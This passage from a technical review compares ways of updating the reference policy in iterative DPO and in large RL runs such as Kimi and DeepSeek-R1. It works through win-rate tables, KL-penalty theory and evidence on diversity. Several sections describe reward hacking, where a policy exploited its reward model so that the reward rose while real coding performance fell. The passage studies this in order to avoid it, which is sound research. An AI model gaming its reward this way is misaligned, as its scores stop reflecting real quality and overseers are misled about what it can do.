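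The table shows results for Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic-HH, a dialogue dataset, and Reddit TL;DR, a summarization dataset. GPT-4 compared responses from each policy with those from ordinary DPO on 500 test prompts. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Update | HH, wins | HH, losses | TL;DR, wins | TL;DR, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, α = 0.6 | 42.4 | 32.4 | 46.6 | 41.2 |
| Soft, α = 0.8 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 19.0 | 75.4 |
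| Hard, every 64 steps | 29.6 | 51.0 | 30.4 | 59.6 |
| Hard, every 128 steps | 39.8 | 40.0 | 36.8 | 49.8 |
| Hard, every 512 steps | 41.8 | 34.2 | 47.4 | 42.0 |

Updating the reference too often clearly hurts, as we would expect from the theory of approximate rounds, where very frequent resets remove the effect of the penalty. Xiong and colleagues also got their best results with an intermediate penalty weight, 0.1 rather than 0.01 or 0.5.

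The benefit of the best settings is less consistent in larger models. In six comparisons across three model sizes and both datasets, DPO with hard updates every 512 steps won more often than it lost in five, and DPO with soft updates at α = 0.6 did so in three. The standard error of the difference between wins and losses is about 4 points, so chance could have reversed several of these results.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found much larger gains with Llama 3 8B. They applied supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained model, then trained it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between responses to general instructions. Hard updates every 32 steps raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 18.2 to 27.7 with DPO and from 14.4 to 28.1 with IPO. Arena-Hard scores rose from 15.9 to 20.2 with DPO and from 17.8 to 21.1 with IPO.

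However, the scores for ordinary DPO and IPO come from an earlier paper whose setup Gorbatovski and colleagues replicated, so some of the difference may be due to implementation differences. Gains were smaller for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3. Hard updates raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 40.3 to 42.8 and left its Arena-Hard score nearly unchanged (32.6 to 32.4).

If every stage were exact, a fixed reference with a weaker penalty could achieve the same result as an updated one, because both rules tilt the starting model by the same fitted reward. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this on Pythia 2.8B by varying the penalty weight for both rules. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The ratings reached a higher peak with an updated reference than with a fixed one, and began to fall at a larger KL divergence from the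 starting model.

This result is better evidence that the reference rule itself has an effect than Xiong and colleagues' comparison is, because a weaker penalty did not make up for the fixed reference. It also means that the effect comes from incomplete training, so the formulas for exact rounds cannot predict its size or guarantee that it will have the same sign on another model.

### Updating the reference between stages of a curriculum

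Li, Yan and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.6-7B on about 21,000 fixed preference pairs. They separately varied whether they ordered the pairs from easy to hard and whether they reset the reference after each stage. The table converts their percentages on two benchmarks into counts of responses with hallucinations, meaning claims that the image contradicts.

| Order of pairs | Reference | Object HalBench, of 300 | MMHal Bench, of 96 |
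|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | Updated | 21 | 31 |
| Easy to hard | Fixed | 29 | 36 |
| Unsorted | Updated | 27 | 38 |
| Unsorted | Fixed | 27 | 40 |

With sorted data, models trained with an updated reference gave eight fewer hallucinated responses out of 300 and five fewer out of 96 than models trained with a fixed one. With unsorted data, updating the reference made almost no difference. Li, Yan and colleagues conclude that sorting the data and updating the reference reinforce each other, but the counts are too small to establish that, because differences of this size often arise by chance.

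The effect of the order is somewhat clearer. With hard-to-easy training, the count on Object HalBench rose from 30 after the first stage to 37 after the last, compared with 21 for the normal order. The order would not matter if each stage were solved exactly, so a real difference would be another sign of incomplete training.

### References that combine earlier policies

The most recent comparison is Fu and Xue (May 2026). In their runs with 10% of the labels flipped, averaging earlier policies into the reference reduced the third-round decline. The table gives third-round win rates against the initial fine-tuned model for several such references, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge.

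| Reference | Prompts like the training data | Prompts from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Last policy | 59.7 | 51.1 |
| Learned weights, almost all on one policy | 63.0 | 57.1 |
| Equal weights | 63.7 | 57.2 |
| Learned weights, spread over several policies | 68.4 | 58.7 |

On prompts from another dataset, putting nearly all the weight on a single policy gained 6.0 points, compared with 7.6 for the best mixture. Averaging several policies therefore accounts for little of the improvement on those prompts, though it matters more on prompts like the training data. Fu and Xue don't report a run that uses the initial model as the reference in all three rounds, so a fixed reference might have prevented the decline just as well.

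In their experiment, training and evaluation can share a bias because UltraRM-13B both labels the training pairs and provides the reported reward scores. A policy that exploits the reward model's errors would do well in both. The average reward from UltraRM-13B rose from 0.582 to 0.621 over two rounds and then fell to 0.589, and the judge's win rates fell in the same round. Successful optimization of a faulty reward cannot explain this decline, because the reward used to label the training pairs also fell.

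Gorbatovski and colleagues used PairRM to choose the training pairs for their instruction-tuned runs and a different model, GPT-4, to judge the results. The two models can still have the same bias, such as favoring longer answers. Checking final answers in mathematics largely avoids this problem, although Xiong and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes gave a memorized answer after faulty reasoning.

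### When the gains stop

In most published runs, the first round brings the largest gain. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems for three rounds. A second model scored the reasoning steps in each solution, and they retrained this scorer each round on new labels from DeepSeek-V3, a larger language model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

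| Rounds | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 | 86.4 | 55.6 | 20.6 | 56.7 |
| 1 | 71.8 | 90.8 | 61.6 | 26.5 | 62.7 |
| 2 | 73.0 | 90.9 | 63.4 | 28.7 | 64.0 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 62.6 | 34.2 | 65.8 |

The first round accounts for two thirds of the average gain, and for about 60% in Xiong and colleagues' run with resets. Neither run had levelled off after three rounds, but most of the third-round gain in the table comes from Minerva Math, and the score on Gaokao 2023 fell slightly.

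Tu and colleagues also ran six rounds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. Because its performance had almost converged after three rounds, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and then to 1.2, which makes unlikely solutions more frequent. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 32.0 before training to 48.2, close to the 47.7 and 48.8 of two reinforcement-learning runs on the same model. They attribute the later gains to more varied samples, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of temperature from that of additional rounds because both increased together. Its main results do not compare reference rules either.

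The starting model can matter more than the number of rounds. In Tu and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the best of several versions of a single DPO round raised the average score only from 25.4 to 26.5.

As with SPIN, gains can also stop because the policy matches the source of its preferred responses, which leaves little training signal. In *Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024), a search over many reasoning steps supplies the preferred steps, and training teaches the model to choose them without a search. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require several steps, LLaMA2-7B improved by 4% after two rounds. Once direct reasoning did about as well as the search, further training lowered the score. In a variant that began with supervised fine-tuning, the score levelled off instead.

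*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) reports that training on 300,000 math prompts ended when another round brought no significant improvement. Stopping then is a sensible way to save computation, but it leaves unclear whether the policy has converged or is about to get worse.

Later rounds often worsen results. DICE lost most of its gains in the third self-scored round, and in the reward-model experiments with continued training, performance did not recover from overoptimization within four rounds. But when Fu and Xue flipped no labels, the win rate rose in all three rounds even though they reset the reference each round, so resetting alone does not cause a third-round decline.

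### Diversity over the rounds

Most of the evidence on diversity is indirect. Xiong and colleagues report that the variety of sampled solutions falls quickly when they reset the reference, but they infer the importance of this variety from scores. In their main runs, two thirds of each prompt's solutions came from the current policy and one third from the previous policy. When all solutions came from the current policy, the MATH score did not improve in the third round and ended at 49.5 instead of 51.2. Improvement also slowed with the lowest penalty weight, which gave the largest gain in the first round and much smaller ones afterwards.

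A different measure is pass@n, the share of problems for which at least one of n sampled solutions is correct. Xiong and colleagues found that DPO raised pass@n only for small n, and that above 16 samples the trained models did about as well as the starting model. Tu and colleagues' results after one round on Qwen2.5-7B fit this pattern. With correctness labels, the share of MATH500 problems solved by the model's single most likely answer rose from 64.2% to 74.2%, while pass@8 barely changed, from 87.8% to 87.6%.

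These results suggest that training mostly makes existing solutions more likely and adds few new ones, as exact rounds on a correctness reward would. However, pass@n counts only solved problems, so a policy that has shrunk to one correct solution per problem scores as well as one that retains many.

The benefit of majority voting gives a hint about how concentrated a policy is. Taking the most common of 64 sampled answers should help more when the answers vary than when they nearly all agree. In Tu and colleagues' three-round run, the average score with voting was 66.3 before training and 69.2, 68.6 and 70.3 after each round. If these averages cover the same benchmarks as the table, voting beat the single most likely answer by 9.6 points before training and by 6.5, 4.6 and 4.5 points after each round. The policy may have become more concentrated, but better single answers would also narrow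 this gap.

Gorbatovski and colleagues measured overlap between responses with Self-BLEU, a score that rises when generated texts share more wording. At the same overlap, policies trained with updated references received higher ratings than those trained with a fixed one. However, the updated runs reached their best ratings further from the starting model, and overlap tended to increase with that distance, so these results don't show that updating preserves diversity.

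A loss term meant to protect good responses can make concentration worse. Xiong and colleagues added a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen solutions. The final scores fell from 83.9 to 81.7 on GSM8K and from 51.2 to 49.5 on MATH, and the best policy came from the second round instead of the third. They interpret this as a collapse of the distribution. The same term helped a model that had received only 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning, raising its GSM8K score after one round from 57.8 to 61.0.

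### Whether any of these runs could have shown a cycle

None of these runs shows a policy returning to responses it had abandoned. Fu and Xue describe the training as oscillating, but in their main experiment the win rate rises twice and falls once, a pattern that overfitting to noisy labels would also produce.

These experiments could not have produced a rock-paper-scissors cycle, even with many more rounds. Xiong and colleagues label solutions by their final answers, and Fu and Xue start from a reward model's scores. Both methods rank responses consistently, and flipping fewer than half of the labels at random weakens that ranking without making it circular. The other two comparisons use fixed pairs, so a response's score does not depend on the current policy. In all four cases, exact rounds with resets would behave like rounds on fixed rewards.

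Self-play methods with a pairwise judge such as PairRM are better candidates, but the runs of SPPO and magnetic preference optimization lasted at most four rounds.

Xiong and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how many rounds a cycle would take in practice. Their log-odds moved by about 0.6 per round for a reward difference of 1, which corresponds to an exact round with a step size η of about 0.6. In a rock-paper-scissors game where each winner is preferred 80% of the time, a policy with that step size needs nearly 60 rounds to complete one cycle around the equilibrium, so six rounds would cover about a tenth of it. If each winner is preferred only 52% of the time, a cycle takes more than 800 rounds.

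A small language model would be enough for a direct test. Swamy and colleagues demonstrated cycling using a simulated robot and deliberately circular preferences. A similar experiment could train a small language model for dozens of rounds using a judge whose preferences are also circular, with fixed and with updated references and the same total step size, and then compare each policy with all the earlier ones.

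## Large training runs that reset the reference

Developers of reasoning models have run loops like these for thousands of gradient steps, mostly on math and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Huang and colleagues name the DeepSeek models and ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, as examples of training that explicitly resets the reference. They show that the loss used to train the Kimi models has the same effect without an explicit reset.

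### Kimi: a new reference in every iteration

*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) uses the current model as the reference in every iteration. Each iteration samples a group of responses to each problem in a batch, then trains with a squared loss that uses the group's mean reward as its baseline. The updated model becomes the next reference, and the optimizer restarts because each new reference defines a new optimization problem. Optimizers typically keep running averages of past gradients, which would otherwise carry over from the old problem.

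The report's stated objective is to maximize expected reward with no KL penalty. The penalty comes from mirror descent and limits only how far a single iteration moves the policy. The report does not present the reset as a repair for stalled training.

Kimi K2 used the same method. Xu, Lu and colleagues report in a February 2026 post that the method does more than apply a KL penalty with a moving reference. Their paper, *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026), explains that using the mean reward as the baseline makes updates more conservative, especially while the model solves few problems. The table compares one exact round at η = 10 with an exact minimum of the squared loss, where correct answers receive a reward of 1 and all others receive 0.

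| Share of correct answers before the round | After the exponential tilt | After the squared loss with the mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 26% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

On a hard problem, with few correct samples and noisy estimates, the update is much smaller than you would expect from the penalty weight alone. A second round would raise the 26% to about 95%, so the smaller update makes little difference if the rounds continue.

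Since nothing ties the model to its starting point, the reward has to be accurate. For coding problems, the reward in *Kimi k1.5* depends on whether the answer passes test cases. For free-form answers, a trained model judges whether they match the known answer. The Kimi Team excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, where a model can score well with faulty reasoning. It also removed any problem that a model could guess correctly within eight attempts without reasoning.

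The team later added a reward for short responses, which changes what the rounds converge to because correct solutions no longer all earn the same reward. Before weighting, the shortest response in a group gets 0.5 if it is correct and the longest gets −0.5, with the others in between. Because length is scored relative to the group, this difference stays the same even when all the responses have become short. The pressure to shorten therefore continues until all responses have the same length. Exact rounds with this reward would move towards the shortest correct solutions, and a concise but unusual solution could displace more typical ones. The team left the length reward out at first because it slowed early training.

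K2's developers extended the loop to tasks such as creative writing, where the model ranks its own responses by comparing pairs against written criteria. If a response's reward depends on how many of the model's other responses it beats, this part of the loop resembles unanchored self-play, and cyclic judgments could make the policies circle. To prevent forgetting, the developers added a different kind of anchor, a loss on hand-picked, high-quality examples that pulls the model towards fixed data. They also started with a high sampling temperature and lowered it during training to keep the model from settling early on inferior solutions.

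### DeepSeek: longer intervals between resets

The DeepSeek models use GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question. A response's score, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method and also tried it in rounds. After each round, the developers retrained the reward model and reset the reference to the latest policy. The penalty weight was 0.04 (η = 25), and each gradient step used 64 responses to each of 16 questions. The developers had trained the reward model on labels based on whether the final answer was correct.

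Both rounds of training on a model with 7 billion parameters improved the results, the first more than the second, as in most of the smaller experiments. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the gains were about to end.

Later runs replaced the reference on a schedule instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the settings for a run on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The latest policy became the reference every 400 gradient steps, and the penalty weight was only 0.001 (η = 1,000). Each step used 512 responses, 16 to each of 32 questions. The model generated enough responses for 16 steps at a time, so it produced 25 batches, or about 205,000 responses, between resets.

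This schedule separates two roles that the Kimi method combines. Clipping uses the policy that generated the latest batch, which changes every 16 steps, while the reference for the KL penalty changes every 400 steps. In terms of approximate policy mirror descent, each inner loop has 400 steps with fresh data throughout, compared with the one to four steps that Huang and colleagues describe as common.

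Guo and colleagues explain that a policy may diverge far from its initial reference over the thousands of steps needed to train long reasoning. They update the reference to balance exploration against training stability. PPO implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token, but Guo and colleagues put it in the loss. They think a penalty that accumulates over tokens may discourage long responses.

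DeepSeek's largest reasoning run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, applied reinforcement learning to a 671-billion-parameter base model for more than 8,000 steps, without supervised fine-tuning first. If it reset the reference at the same interval as the smaller run, the reference changed about 20 times in the first 8,000 steps. Accuracy on the hardest MATH problems rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier ones soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there.

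### What DeepSeek's penalty measures

The KL penalty in these runs differs from the one in the exact rounds. For each sampled response y, the loss contains the estimate

π_ref(y)/π(y) − log(π_ref(y)/π(y)) − 1.

Averaged over responses from π, this estimate equals KL(π || π_ref). But training follows the gradient of the estimate, which averages over the same responses to the gradient of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref || π). This happens because the estimate changes at the rate 1 − π_ref(y)/π(y) as log π(y) rises. The reverse divergence penalizes a policy for giving low probability to responses that the reference produces.

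With the reverse divergence, the exact solution of a round is no longer the exponential tilt. Setting the derivative to zero gives

π_new(y) = π_ref(y) / (η(λ − r(y))),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with a low reward lose probability much more slowly than under the tilt. Suppose the reference answers correctly half the time, correct answers have a reward of 1 and others 0, and the penalty weight is 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*. The tilt would leave wrong answers a chance of about one in 70 billion. The reverse divergence leaves them 2%, and a second round after a reset reduces this to less than 0.1%.

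A fixed reference would therefore leave some wrong answers that resets can remove, so resets matter more here than under the tilt. The example omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation; including it would reduce the share of wrong answers that remain. The example also assumes that each round is solved exactly, but 400 gradient steps may stop well short of the solution. Many exact rounds still converge to the base model restricted to the correct answers, because each round multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor.

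*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) still penalizes divergence from a reference policy, but it multiplies the divergence estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the sample. With this correction, the gradient matches that of KL(π || π_ref), so the exact solution is again the exponential tilt. The correction matters most for tokens that have become much less likely than under the reference. If a token's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its reference value, the original estimate pushes it back up with a strength of 99. The corrected strength is ln 100, or about 4.6, when the sample comes from the current policy. Both strengths are zero immediately after a reset, so frequent resets also keep the original estimate's error small.

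### Why the length of training depends on the reward

Guo and colleagues trained for thousands of steps only where they trusted the reward. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with a reference answer, and for code, the model's program had to pass tests. No such check exists for helpfulness, so they used a reward model trained on ranked responses. They observed the policy exploiting this reward model, with the reward rising while performance on programming contest problems fell.

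This is the overoptimization that exact rounds would produce with a faulty reward, and resetting the reference would not prevent it. To avoid it on tasks without a reliable signal, they stopped reinforcement learning after hundreds of steps and relied on supervised data from human annotators. With a reset every 400 steps, such a run would reset the reference at most twice. They describe scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward model as an open problem.

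The evidence for combining many resets with long training is therefore strongest on problems with checkable answers, where moving further from the base model is less likely to lower the true reward. Even there, the check covers only some properties of a response. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for using one language consistently. The model mixed languages more and more during training without the reward. Adding the reward kept language consistency stable but slightly worsened results on a coding benchmark.

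If each round were exact, a reward for correctness would cause this drift toward mixed-language answers only if those answers were correct more often. The small loss on coding fits that explanation, but an inexact update could also have shifted probability between equally good answers. A fixed reference would penalize the drift whatever its cause, whereas a reset makes the drift so far part of the new reference.

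### Diversity and late changes in behavior

*DeepSeekMath* compares the model before and after reinforcement learning by sampling many solutions to each problem. Training raised the share of problems on which the most common answer was correct, but not the share on which at least one of n samples was correct (pass@n). The developers conclude that training made the model more likely to give correct responses it could already produce, without improving its fundamental abilities. They suspect this is partly because they took all their questions from the instruction-tuning data and used a simple sampling method.

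This agrees with the smaller DPO experiments and with the limit of exact rounds. Measuring how many different correct solutions survived would require the policy's entropy before and after each reset, and ideally the number of distinct solution methods per problem.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is also evidence that a policy can keep changing long after some of its scores level off. Guo and colleagues counted words associated with reflection, such as "wait" and "mistake", and found that their frequency rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000, long after accuracy on easier problems had stabilized.

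In exact rounds, a rare kind of response can become common late in training if it is correct more often than the alternatives. The late increase could therefore reflect continued progress on hard problems, or it could come from approximate updates that favor some correct solutions over others. Either way, the policy had not settled after 8,000 steps, though a flat accuracy curve on the easier problems would have suggested that it had.

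### Testing the reset itself

These runs show that developers can reset the reference many times and still train a strong model, but not whether the resets caused any of the gains. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which Guo and colleagues value at $202,000, so repeating it with a fixed reference would be expensive. Repeating the 32-billion-parameter run with different reset intervals, or with no resets, would cost less.

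*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a small-scale comparison of this kind. One run reset the reference in every iteration. The other kept the reference fixed but divided the penalty weight by i in iteration i. If every iteration were solved exactly, the two runs would produce identical policies, but the run with resets did better. According to the paper, this is because a reset keeps the policy close to the region where the previous iteration found good responses, while a weaker penalty towards the original model allows the policy to leave that region.

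The paper also varied the number of gradient steps between resets when training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize text. Over 1,500 steps, longer intervals gave a higher true reward at the same KL divergence, and perhaps a higher final reward. If each round reached its exact solution, the interval would not affect the reward at a given divergence, so the improvement there must come from how closely each round approaches its solution. Any increase in final reward could also come from having fewer resets in the fixed number of steps, which keeps the policy closer to the original model and limits overoptimization of the learned reward.

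In Huang and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, resetting the reference every 10 steps reached the goal in fewer gradient steps than resetting it every 100. Their reward was exact, so there was no risk in moving quickly away from the base model. The best interval may therefore depend on how reliable the reward is, and an interval that works for checkable math problems could be too short for a learned reward model.
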